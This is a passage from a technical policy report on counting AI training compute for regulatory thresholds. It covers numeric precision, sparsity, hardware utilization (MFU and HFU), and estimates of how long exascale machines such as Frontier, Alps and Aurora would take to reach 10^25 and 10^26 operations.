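Counting operations equally at every precision also makes sense if models trained with the same number of operations are about equally capable. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla make this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They state that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations, but they cite no experiment for this. Switching from FP32 to FP16 typically halves training time, so developers have a strong reason to use FP16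 regardless of the law.

If operations were weighted by precision, a developer who switched from BF16 to FP8 would halve the counted total as well as finish training sooner, perhaps with almost no loss of model quality. A weighted limit would therefore allow more capable models each time the industry adopted a shorter format. If all operations count equally, the limit on the model stays the same, but a given cluster reaches it sooner.

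New number formats take several years to become standard. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models by about their third year and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard by around 2028, possibly followed by 4-bit training. The data are incomplete because developers of many recent high-profile models publish few technical details. The early adopters that Epoch AI could identify were often in the top tenth of models by training compute for their year, so new formats tend to appear first in the models closest to the legal limits.

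### How very low precision affects learning

The claim that format matters little becomes weaker as numbers get shorter. Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data. *QuEST* (2025), a paper on training with very few bits, uses the form

L = A · (N · eff(P))^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E

L is the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the precision in bits. The researchers estimate the constants from experiments. Low precision makes a model perform as if it had fewer parameters, and eff(P) is the fraction it effectively keeps. If eff(P) is 0.5, a model with 10 billion parameters predicts only as well as a full-precision model with 5 billion.

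*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) uses a similar idea and tests it on models with 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters. According to its fitted law, a model trained below 4 bits would need to be more than four times as large to keep the same loss. Counting operations equally at every precision would then overstate what a very low-precision run achieves, because many of its operations only make up for the lost precision.

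*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that when a model is trained at low precision, training data beyond a certain amount makes it worse. That amount is higher for larger models and at higher precision. Operations on the extra data still count towards a legal limit, although they reduce the model's quality. The same paper finds that the law in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, which was fitted to integer formats, fits floating-point training poorly at low precision. The number of bits alone therefore does not determine the loss.

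The training method also matters. *QuEST* reports stable training with 1-bit weights and activations (the intermediate values passed between layers), and the best trade-off at around 4 bits. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study of a basic training algorithm, finds that where rounding happens in the calculation changes how quickly the error falls as compute grows. It also concludes that low precision does not necessarily set a minimum error.

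These results are a poor basis for a legal weight. The factor eff(P) depends on how a developer rounds numbers, so a regulator would need a new value for each method, and the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Precision* used models far smaller than those trained with about 10^25 operations. Researchers often weight operations in their own work. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* gives each operation a weight that depends on its precision, and cites other scaling studies that do the same. Two models with "equal compute" in such a paper may therefore have very different totals under EU guidance.

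Counting FP32, BF16 and probably FP8 operations equally is a reasonable approximation. If 4-bit training becomes common, regulators will have more reason to revisit the rule.

### Several formats in one run

Most large training runs already mix a short format with FP32. Under equal counting, the mixture doesn't change a total based on 6 · P · D, but it affects the hardware formula, which needs a peak speed for a particular format. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the matrix multiplications, because the other steps add very little. If a run changes format partway through, they calculate each phase separately.

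Operations are harder to count when a run alternates between formats within a phase. Suppose a run does half its operations in FP8 and half in BF16, at the same utilization, on a chip that is twice as fast in FP8. An operator who applied the FP8 peak to the whole running time would report 50% too many operations, which exceeds the Commission's 30% margin of error. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend using the peak of the shortest format when jobs in different formats share a chip and their use can't be separated, accepting the overestimate as the cautious choice.

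Emulated FP64 raises a different problem because it replaces each FP64 multiplication with many short ones. Under the original Ozaki scheme, a program might split the 53 significant bits of each number into eight slices of seven bits. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of the other takes 64 short multiplications, or 36 if the program skips the pairs too small to affect the result.

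One emulated FP64 multiplication could count as 1 operation under a formula based on the model's design, or as 36 or 64 under the hardware formula, which uses the chip's 8-bit peak. Weighting by bit length would reduce the hardware count to between 4.5 and 8 times that of an ordinary FP64 multiplication. The Commission's annex has no rule for emulation. Counting the FP64 operation once seems the better reading, since the additional work makes the arithmetic more accurate without training the model any further. The annex already lets developers leave out calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory.

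Language models do not need FP64, so emulating it is unlikely to matter for the largest commercial runs. Emulation could matter for scientific models trained on newer chips with little FP64 hardware.

### Skipped zeros and one-bit networks

Sparsity also complicates the count. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, and the chip skips them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations on non-zero parameters. Under this rule, if the whole model uses the pattern, P in the formula 6 · P · D is half the total number of parameters.

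Their advice for the hardware formula is less clear. They suggest replacing the usual peak speed with the peak speed for sparse matrices. But that higher peak includes multiplications the chip skips, so using it would double the count. The usual peak, which export officials also use for TPP, gives a count closer to the number of operations the chip executes.

In a network with one-bit parameters, each parameter is either +1 or −1. Multiplying by it leaves a number unchanged or flips its sign, so the chip only has to add or subtract. Erben and colleagues estimate that this could lower the factor of 6 in 6 · P · D to 0.16 for BitNet, a design of this type. A run that would otherwise count as 10^25 operations would then count as about 2.7 × 10^23.

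The estimate relies on energy use. For a model with 30 billion parameters, one multiplication and one addition together take 7.66 picojoules in FP16 and 0.20 in BitNet, a ratio of about 38. Erben and colleagues divide 6 by this ratio to get 0.16. But an addition that uses less energy is still one operation. Removing every multiplication from training and keeping every addition would lower the factor only from 6 to 3. Erben and colleagues also advise developers to count the operations actually performed, which is hard to reconcile with 0.16.

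If parameters and activations both have only one bit, a chip can replace multiplication with a logical comparison and process 64 pairs in a single instruction. The state laws do not make clear whether that counts as one integer operation, 64 or none, because a logical comparison is not ordinary arithmetic. A bit-length rule modelled on TPP would also have to specify how to count such an instruction. Because it uses the longer input, it would treat an operation on a one-bit parameter and an 8-bit activation as an 8-bit operation.

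### A scientific model trained in FP32

Some scientific models need longer number formats than language models do. One example is MatRIS-MoE, which predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained it in FP32 because they consider shorter formats too inaccurate for stable simulations of moving atoms (*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, 2026). They ran it on LineShine and on CNIS, a Chinese machine with 45,056 accelerators that is not among the exascale systems on the TOP500 list.

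The usual factor of 6 does not apply to this model. The program calculates forces from how the predicted energy changes as atoms move. To train on those forces, it has to differentiate a second time, so each cycle has one forward phase and three backward phases. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the operations with a profiler, a tool that records what a program executes. For the largest version, with 11.5 billion parameters, 1,000 training cycles took 2.97 × 10^21 operations. At the average speed they report for CNIS, including start-up, that would take about 65 minutes.

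The total is about 1/3,400 of the EU threshold. Weighting operations by bit length would double it to 5.9 × 10^21, but the physics requires the extra precision, which does not make the model more general. The total also comes from a speed test rather than a finished model. Zhou and colleagues fully trained only the smallest version, with 1.09 billion parameters. A larger run would not necessarily bring the model under the EU's rules, because the Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include one trained with 10^24 operations only to simulate physical systems.

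An inspector who assumed the wrong format would make a much larger error. Each CNIS accelerator has a peak of 65.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 470 trillion in FP16. The program reached 35.5% of the FP32 peak on the full machine. Applying that percentage to the FP16 peak would overstate the total by a factor of about seven. An inspector could also infer the wrong format from network traffic, because the program compresses some data to FP16 before sending it between accelerators but does the arithmetic in FP32.

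### Speed limits applied to named machines

The choice of number format matters most for limits stated in FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten give no number format for the two proposed caps, 10^19 (Miotti and colleagues) and 10^20 (Aguirre). The table compares six machines with those caps, using their HPL results and the peaks given earlier.

| Machine | HPL result as a share of 10^19 | 16-bit peak as a share of 10^19 | 8-bit peak as a share of 10^20 |
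|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 22% | 109% | 44% (INT8) |
| El Capitan | 18% | 437% | 87% (FP8) |
| Frontier | 14% | 145% | 15% (INT8) |
| Aurora | 10% | 535% | 107% (INT8) |
| JUPITER Booster | 10% | 233% | 47% (FP8) |
| Alps | 4% | 106% | 21% (FP8) |

A cap of 10^19 FLOP/s would allow Frontier if the rule used its HPL rating of 1.35 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but forbid it if the rule used its 16-bit peak of 1.45 × 10^19. The same is true of the other five machines. CNIS would also exceed the cap in FP16 but not in FP64, with theoretical peaks of 2.1 × 10^19 and 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s respectively.

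LineShine and Alps exceed the cap so narrowly that a different chip count could put them below it. The table's figure for LineShine is based on an assumed 22,680 nodes, but Zhou and colleagues describe the full machine as having 20,480. With 20,480 nodes, LineShine's 16-bit peak would be 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just below the cap.

Only Aurora exceeds 10^20 operations per second, and only in INT8. That result is doubtful because a cap stated in FLOP/s may not cover integer operations. The INT8 peak also comes from Intel's datasheet, and would be about 6 × 10^19 at the lower clock rate that Aurora's Rpeak implies. El Capitan stays below 10^20 in FP8, but would reach about 1.7 × 10^20 if inspectors used a peak that assumes half the matrix entries are zero.

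A speed limit can be made more precise by setting a separate threshold for each number format, as an existing US rule does. KPMG (2022) quotes the export-control definition of a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64 or 200 petaflop/s in FP32, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. The two speeds are equal when multiplied by bit length. By the same conversion, a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats would correspond to 2 × 10^19 in 8-bit formats and 2.5 × 10^18 in FP64. Frontier would exceed the 16-bit limit but not the 8-bit limit or, judged by its Rpeak, the FP64 limit. A rule with such a cap would therefore also have to specify whether exceeding the limit in one format is enough, as it is for chips under TPP.

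## How much of the peak a training run achieves

In the hardware formula, C = N · L · H · U, U is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. The European Commission's annex assumes 50% in its H100 example. On Alps, whose chips have the same 16-bit peak as the H100, engineers training a 70-billion-parameter model in 2026 measured 20% to 33%, not counting time lost to restarts. Applying the annex's 50% to that run would overstate its training compute by at least half.

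### Model operations and hardware operations

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. If all the chips together process r tokens per second,

MFU = 6 · P · r / (N · H)

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute. If they execute E operations per second,

HFU = E / (N · H)

Suppose 1,000 H100 chips train a model with 10 billion parameters at 5 million tokens per second. Training requires 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s at that speed. The chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the MFU is 30%.

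The chips may execute more operations than the model requires in order to save memory. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and those of a large model can take up more memory than the chips have. Many programs therefore use activation checkpointing, which keeps only the values that enter each block of layers and runs the block forward again when the backward pass reaches it. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter for each token, raising the total from six to eight. In the example, the chips would then execute 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the HFU would be 40% while the MFU stayed at 30%.

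Developers often repeat only part of the forward pass, so HFU can lie anywhere between the MFU and about four-thirds of it. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) recomputed only the expert blocks of a model with 100 billion parameters. Expert blocks are the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that each process only some of the tokens. For a model with 220 billion parameters, they also recomputed the attention blocks, which compare tokens with one another.

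MFU is the right value of U for a legal total in the EU because the annex lets developers leave out calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory. Using HFU instead could overstate the total by a third, which alone exceeds the Commission's 30% tolerance.

Developers also define MFU in slightly different ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the operations that compare tokens, which made up about 2% of the total in that model's main training phase.

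Monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi display a third figure, "GPU utilization", which is the share of recent time the chip was running at least one program, however little of the chip that program used. A chip that spends half its time exchanging data with other chips can show nearly 100%, because the exchange runs as a program on the chip. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which operates Alps, is developing a more informative measure for its users. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes "saturation scorers" that compare a program's activity with the limits of the hardware, and presents the scores as approximate, for use in early tests.

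### Nominal and achievable peaks

A utilization figure also depends on the peak used to calculate it. Each MI250X accelerator in Frontier has two halves that software treats as separate GPUs, and each half has a 16-bit peak of 191.5 trillion FLOP/s. Papers about Frontier usually count the halves, so multiplying their "GPU" count by the peak of a full accelerator would double the system's calculated peak. Aurora's chips also have two halves, called tiles.

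Chips rarely reach their nominal peak even when they do nothing but multiply large matrices. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) measured 125 trillion FLOP/s on one half of an MI250X, 65% of its nominal peak. Nvidia's A100 reached 90%, and for the GH200 chips in Alps the paper cites an Nvidia benchmark result of 82%. Some researchers calculate utilization relative to the speed a chip can reach in practice instead of its nominal peak. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), about a language model trained on Frontier, gives 87% "achievable" utilization for the program before it ran at full scale. Multiplying that percentage by the nominal peak would greatly overstate the number of operations.

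Two papers support a 16-bit peak for each Aurora chip well below the 839 trillion FLOP/s in Intel's datasheet. *AERIS* (2025), the paper on the weather model, gives 458 trillion, and tests in *Aurora* (2025), a paper on the machine's design, reached about 420 trillion. The weather model achieved 37% of the 458 trillion peak, and an operator who applied that percentage to the datasheet peak would overstate the total compute by 83%.

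Power limits widen the gap between nominal and real peaks. CSCS caps each GH200 module, which combines a GPU, a CPU and their memory, at 660 watts. *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) reports a limit of about 680 watts on JUPITER, although the module is designed to draw 900 to 1,000 watts. A chip lowers its clock rate to stay within the limit. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chips in Alps therefore cannot reach the nominal 989 trillion FLOP/s, so an MFU based on that figure understates the efficiency of the Apertus training program.

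How a chip divides its power also affects its speed. According to Coles and colleagues, power rather than heat usually limits language-model training on these modules. Nvidia's vBoost setting slows the memory and speeds up the arithmetic circuits within the same power budget, which increased the number of tokens processed per second. Neither the cap nor the setting distorts an operation count if U comes from a run under the same conditions and H is the same nominal peak.

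### What slows the chips down

Large models have to be divided among many chips, which then spend time exchanging data. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) estimate that training takes at least 14 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs at least 14 terabytes, while half an MI250X has 64 gigabytes. They spread each copy of the model over 512 half-chips.

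Dash and colleagues combined several ways of dividing the work. In tensor parallelism, a group of chips shares each matrix multiplication and combines the results in every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text and average their corrections after each batch. Tensor parallelism requires the most communication between chips, so they kept it within a node, where the links are fastest.

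A pipeline also leaves chips idle at the start and end of each batch, while it fills and empties. With p stages and a batch cut into m portions, the idle time is about (p − 1)/m of the working time. The trillion-parameter model had 64 stages and 1,600 portions, so the idle time was about 4% of the working time. With 64 portions, the two would have been almost equal. Larger batches keep the pipeline full, but Dash and colleagues warn that very large ones can make training fail, which limits how much of Frontier one model can use efficiently.

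The network between nodes is a weak point of many scientific machines. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) compares a Frontier node with Nvidia's DGX A100, a server common in AI clusters. The DGX sends data to other nodes twice as fast, at 200 gigabytes per second, and its internal links are nearly three times as fast. Because the DGX also has a higher peak speed, its advantage in bandwidth between nodes is only about a fifth relative to arithmetic. On Frontier, compressing data before sending it made training up to 40% faster than the standard method, and arranging the exchanges to suit Frontier's links added another 71%.

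Faster chips can lower utilization if the network stays the same. Singh and colleagues ran their training software, AxoNN, on Alps and on Perlmutter, a US machine with A100 chips. Both machines have one 25-gigabyte-per-second network connection per GPU. On 4,096 GPUs, AxoNN achieved 48.5% of the peak on Perlmutter and 27% on Alps. Each Alps GPU still did almost 1.8 times as much work as a Perlmutter GPU, but its nominal peak is more than three times as high. Singh and colleagues also list results of 52% and 55% from other groups on thousands of A100 chips, so the annex's 50% fits well-tuned clusters of that generation. The Beam report gives only 21% for steady training on Nvidia's newer B300.

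Software written for other chips can slow training as much as the network can. Most training programs target Nvidia hardware, and Dash and colleagues had to convert one for Frontier's AMD chips. On the same machine, Singh and colleagues found that one kind of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of the peak while others reached 55%. Their program then timed three variants of each multiplication during the first batch and kept the fastest. This cut the computing time per batch from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds for a model with 320 billion parameters, although smaller models gained only a few percent. On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues made training up to 1.71 times as fast by rewriting the expert blocks of their models. Two projects that use the same number of chip-hours on one machine may therefore perform very different numbers of operations.

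Other users of a shared machine can slow a run too. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) examines this on Alps, JUPITER and two other European machines, and concludes that tests on an otherwise quiet system can mislead. Its benchmark sends real data between chips but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses. On one node, a real training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark, so the study is better evidence about interference than about utilization. In the first Apertus campaign on Alps, Coles and colleagues traced much of the variation in speed to other jobs using the same storage system.

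### Short tests on Frontier and Alps

The table shows results from short tests, as shares of the nominal 16-bit peak. The chip counts are for full accelerators.

| Test | Machine | Parameters | Chips | Length | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 22 billion | Not given | Short test | 38.4% |
| Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 175 billion | Not given | Short test | 36.1% |
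| Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 1 trillion | 512 | 10 batches | 32.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Frontier | 40 billion | 2,048 | 10 batches | 37.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | Frontier | 320 billion | 16,384 | 10 batches | 22.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Alps | 60 billion | 6,144 | 10 batches | 23.4% |

Press reports described the 2023 test by Dash and colleagues as the training of a trillion-parameter model. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who works on AI systems, objected in a blog post, *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, that the test produced no trained model and that the researchers had passed some data through a model of that size to measure the speed. The paper supports this reading, since it gives performance as its aim and rules out training the models to completion. Ten batches amount to tens of millions of tokens, while the paper's example of a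 full run uses 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would exceed the threshold in the US state laws.

Lockwood nevertheless considers the test important, because it showed that a machine without Nvidia chips could train very large models efficiently. The test is also reasonable evidence of the speed Frontier could reach with 2023 software, but its result shouldn't be scaled up to the whole machine. When Singh and colleagues ran AxoNN on Frontier, doubling the hardware from 16,384 to 32,768 half-chips (about 43% of the machine) raised the speed by only 35%, from 1.02 to 1.38 exaflop/s.

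The Frontier percentages are probably closer to HFU than to MFU. Dash and colleagues reported the operations the hardware executed and said this count closely matched the operations the model required. But they used activation checkpointing, so the two counts should have differed by up to a third. Singh and colleagues call their measure "model flops", yet one of their forecasts implies that it includes recomputation. They expected 8,192 half-chips, which had sustained 571 petaflop/s, to train a model with 80 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in 25.5 days. That comes to 1.26 × 10^24 operations, or 7.9 per parameter per token. A count without recomputation would give about 6. If their measure does include recomputation, the MFU on 32,768 half-chips was about 17%, and only a little over 1 exaflop/s of the reported 1.38 exaflop/s would count under the annex.

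### Longer runs on Frontier, Alps and Aurora

A language model training run on Frontier, covering 795 billion tokens, achieved a somewhat smaller share of the peak than these tests. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* reports 52 to 64 trillion FLOP/s per half-chip on 4,096 half-chips, or 27% to 33% of the nominal peak. The AxoNN test reached 37.6% on the same number. The models and programs differed, so the length of the run explains only part of the gap. The team also had to write its own code for exchanging data because of a communication fault in the AMD system.

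A group of Swiss institutions trained Apertus, an open family of language models, on Alps. The main run for the first 70-billion-parameter version, released in September 2025, took about three months. Coles and colleagues report that training on 4,096 chips processed 723 tokens per second per chip. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 304 trillion FLOP/s per chip, an MFU of about 31%.

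Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, continued training the earlier models on text, images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues report the sustained speed of each stage, measured over its longest uninterrupted stretch. The table compares this with the delivered speed, which is the number of tokens divided by all the hours the jobs ran. The smaller model used 1,024 chips and the larger one 2,048.

| Model and stage | Hours | Separate jobs | MFU | Sustained tokens/s per chip | Delivered tokens/s per chip |
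|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, stage 1 | 44 | 11 | 30% | 5,474 | 5,000 |
| 8 billion, stage 2 | 155 | 19 | 27% | 4,899 | 4,900 |
| 8 billion, stage 3 | 21 | 5 | 30% | 5,438 | 5,200 |
| 70 billion, stage 1 | 158 | 21 | 33% | 713 | 340 |
| 70 billion, stage 2 | 463 | 65 | 26% | 562 | 350 |
| 70 billion, stage 3 | 113 | 15 | 20% | 428 | 480 |

Utilization fell further when the team trained the models on longer documents. In the last step, with a context of 262,144 tokens, the larger model reached 17% of the nominal peak and the smaller one 18%. Each token in the smaller model also took about 4.6 times as many operations in that step as in stage 1, because the chips compared it with many more tokens. Multiplying tokens by 6 · P would miss most of those operations.

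The runs on Aurora that Vooturi and colleagues describe were also real training, at least for the smaller models. The team trained two models, each using 1.3 billion parameters per token, on 4 trillion tokens with 1,536 chips. They trained a 220-billion-parameter model only briefly, and report a scaling efficiency of about 90% for it on 6,144 chips, roughly a tenth of the machine. Scaling efficiency here compares the speed per chip with that of the same program on 192 chips. It cannot serve as U, because a program that used 10% of the peak on 192 chips and 9% on 6,144 would also have a scaling efficiency of 90%.

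For JUPITER, the Apertus runs are the best guide, because JUPITER and the machine that ran them both use GH200 modules, with similar power limits and the same network speed per chip. El Capitan is harder to judge. It reached 38% of its 16-bit peak on HPL-MxP, a benchmark that suits the hardware better than training does, so assuming that a language model would reach 50% there would require strong evidence. LineShine's processors have no separate accelerators, so results from GPU machines are of little use in estimating its training performance.

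### Why a short test overstates a long run

Speed tests usually leave out interruptions to training. Singh and colleagues timed ten batches and averaged the last eight to exclude the slow start. Excluding it is sensible for comparing programs, but a run that lasts weeks has many slow starts. It also has to save checkpoints (copies of the model and its training state) so that it can resume after a failure. The first Apertus run saved one every 250 batches. With batches of 16.8 million tokens, that was about every 24 minutes at full speed on 4,096 chips, and a failure could destroy that much work.

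Some faults appear only at large scale or after a restart. Coles and colleagues describe a defect in an Nvidia software library that occasionally crashed small jobs but made large ones almost certain to fail at the start. During the Apertus 1.5 campaign, speed on 256 nodes fell to about a tenth, but only after a job had resumed from a checkpoint, so a benchmark that always began with a fresh model would not have revealed the problem. The Apertus team was also limited to training at night and on weekends for about two weeks, because another project needed all of Alps.

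Xu, Turki and colleagues put the delivered speed of the 70-billion-parameter model about 30% below the sustained speed. They attribute the gap to starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. The smaller model lost only about 2%, although its jobs were interrupted about as often per hour. Each restart loses more time for the larger model, whose full checkpoint is about 1.2 terabytes.

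The 30% is a rough figure. In stage 3, the delivered speed is higher than the sustained speed, which is possible only because the sustained speed comes from a single stretch that was slower than the rest. If interruptions accounted for the whole gap, each of the 101 jobs would have lost more than two hours. Some of the gap may instead come from stretches when the program ran slowly.

The first Apertus run seems to have lost less. At 723 tokens per second per chip, its 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 million chip-hours, and Coles and colleagues put the actual use at "over 6 million". That figure is too imprecise to rule out a loss of 10% or more. The Beam report gives a clearer comparison, with an MFU of 21% in steady training and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Even the 18% covers only time when the program was completing training steps.

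### From an error in utilization to an error in the total

C is proportional to U, so a 50% error in utilization produces a 50% error in the operation count. U also has to match the time L. A sustained MFU applies to the hours in which the model was actually training, while an operator's records usually show how long the jobs occupied the chips. Over its three main stages, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model averaged about 25% of the nominal peak at its sustained speeds, but only about 17% across all 734 hours. The next table shows the effect of multiplying the full 734 hours by different values of U.

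| Utilization applied to all 734 hours | Estimated total, relative to the logged work | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the annex's example | 2.9 times | No |
| 33%, the fastest stage | 1.9 times | No |
| 25%, the sustained average | 1.5 times | No |
| 20%, the slowest stage | 1.2 times | Yes |
| 17%, the delivered average | 1.0 times | Yes |

Even with the correct chip-hours, a typical utilization figure for the machine is barely accurate enough. An estimate based on 26%, the middle of the range for the larger Apertus model, would be 30% too high if the true figure were 20%, and 21% too low if it were 33%. This uncertainty can determine whether a run near a threshold is counted as above or below it. Chip-hours that give 8 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilization give 1.3 × 10^25 at 33%, which is above the EU threshold.

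Developers can avoid the problem by measuring MFU in their own run, but the hardware formula then no longer gives a separate check. They calculate MFU from the number of parameters and the speed in tokens per second. When they multiply MFU by the peak and the running time, the hardware terms cancel, leaving 6 · P · D, the formula based on the model's design. If a developer misstated the number of tokens, both methods would repeat the error. An independent estimate needs a value of U from another source, such as the chips' operation counters (corrected for recomputation) or a similar program on the same machine.

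## How long exascale machines need to reach 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Rearranging the hardware formula gives the time a machine needs to reach a limit. Chips on a shared machine rarely work on one model around the clock, so the formula needs one more term:

t = C / (N · H · U · A)

Here t is the calendar time in seconds and C is the limit in FLOP. As before, N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the utilization. A is availability, the share of calendar time in which the chips are working on the run.

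### Frontier as a worked example

Frontier's HPL speed of 1.353 × 10^18 FLOP/s can replace the product N · H · U, which gives

10^25 / (1.353 × 10^18) ≈ 7.4 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 86 days

The 16-bit calculation uses Frontier's 37,888 accelerators, their peak of 383 trillion FLOP/s each, and the 32% utilization that Dash and colleagues measured for a trillion-parameter model:

10^25 / (37,888 × 383 × 10^12 × 0.32) ≈ 2.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 25 days

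Reaching 10^26 operations takes ten times as long as reaching 10^25, or about 2.3 years at the HPL speed and just over eight months at the 16-bit speed.

*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists 9,408 nodes for Frontier, while *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) lists 9,856. The difference changes the 25-day figure by only about one day.

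The utilization is less certain, because Dash and colleagues measured it on only 512 accelerators. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from a weather and climate model. It reports a sustained 4.1 exaflop/s in BF16 on 65,536 of Frontier's half-chips, or 86% of the machine. That is 33% of the nominal peak, so 32% is attainable at nearly full scale, at least for a model of this kind. A later paper, *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), lists the same run at about 16% in a comparison table. The lower figure matches a calculation that gives each half-chip the peak of a whole accelerator. Combining it with Frontier's true peak would give an estimate of 50 days instead of 25.

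### Six machines compared

The next table shows how many days each machine would need to reach 10^25 FLOP if it ran without interruption. These times are calculated from published speeds and chip counts, not announced by the operators. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as long.

| Machine | At HPL speed | At 30% of 16-bit peak | At a measured training speed | Run that supplied the measured speed |
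|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 53 | 35 | 75 | Satellite-image model, 90% of the processors |
| El Capitan | 64 | 9 | – | – |
| Frontier | 86 | 27 | 28 | ORBIT-2, 86% of the accelerators |
| Aurora | 114 | 7 to 13 | 11 | AERIS, 95% of the nodes |
| JUPITER Booster | 116 | 17 | – | – |
| Alps | 266 | 36 | 93 | Apertus, 38% of the accelerators |

The longer language-model runs on Frontier and Alps achieved close to 30% utilization. Aurora has two values in that column because its 16-bit peak is uncertain. The shorter time is based on the peak in Intel's datasheet, and the longer one is based on the peak in the AERIS paper.

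The measured speeds apply only to the part of the machine that each run used. Apertus used a small part of Alps. At the Apertus speed per chip, all 10,752 Alps accelerators would need about 35 days to reach 10^25 operations. JUPITER has the same kind of chip, so the same speed per chip suggests 16 days for the whole machine.

El Capitan is likely to remain the hardest to estimate. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) used the full machine for six hours before Lawrence Livermore switched it to classified work. The nine-day estimate for El Capitan therefore relies on an assumed utilization, and at 15% utilization it would be 18 days.

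Papers often report a peak speed next to the sustained one, but only the sustained speed belongs in this formula. The sustained 10.21 exaflop/s in *AERIS* is measured over the entire training loop, including reading the data and combining the corrections from different copies of the model. The peak of 11.21 exaflop/s excludes those steps. The gap is wider on LineShine, where Zhang and colleagues sustained 1.54 exaflop/s and peaked at 2.16. Using the peak would shorten the LineShine estimate from 75 days to 54.

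### Why the HPL estimate errs in both directions

For the machines with GPUs, the time estimated from HPL is too long because it leaves out the fast 16-bit circuits. It is three times as long as the measured figure for Frontier and ten times as long for Aurora.

A training time estimated from HPL speed is too short for LineShine. Training the 6.3-billion-parameter satellite-image model in BF16 sustained only 70% of the speed the machine reaches in FP64 on HPL, and 15.7% of its 16-bit peak. Zhang and colleagues attribute this more to software and memory than to arithmetic. Most training software assumes GPUs, and on CPUs, launching and scheduling many small operations takes a noticeable share of the time. The existing communication libraries also handled BF16 data poorly. The fast memory is fast only for nearby cores. They measured 450 gigabytes per second for local access and 45 for access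 from the other processor in the node. These problems affect HPL much less because it uses a few very large multiplications and has been tuned for years. Better software may reduce LineShine's 75 days, but the 35 days in the 30% column would require almost twice the measured utilization.

An HPL estimate also assumes that one job uses the whole machine. In the largest language-model test on Frontier, Singh and colleagues sustained 1.38 exaflop/s on 43% of the accelerators. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take 84 days, close to the HPL estimate of 86. The two figures agree by coincidence, because the HPL estimate assumes a slower numerical precision than training uses but more than twice as many accelerators as the test used.

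### How far the answers move

The table below varies utilization and availability for a run on all of Frontier. The lowest utilization, 17%, comes from that large test, after subtracting the operations the chips probably repeated to save memory. The other two utilizations are the lowest and highest values from a long run on 2,048 accelerators.

| Utilization | 10^25, no interruptions | 10^25, 65% availability | 10^26, 65% availability |
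|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 47 days | 72 days | 2.0 years |
| 27% | 30 days | 45 days | 1.2 years |
| 33% | 24 days | 37 days | 1.0 year |

The 65% comes from the first Apertus run. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken 59 days at full-scale speed, but it took about three months, so the chips did roughly 65% of the work that 4,096 of them could have done in that time. The shortfall includes restarts, pauses for other users and any periods on fewer chips, since *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives 4,096 only as the maximum. At the same pace, a run of this size would reach 10^25 operations in about 143 days instead of 93, and 10^26 in almost four years.

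If U includes the time lost to restarts, A should cover only the periods when no job was running. Otherwise the estimate counts that time twice.

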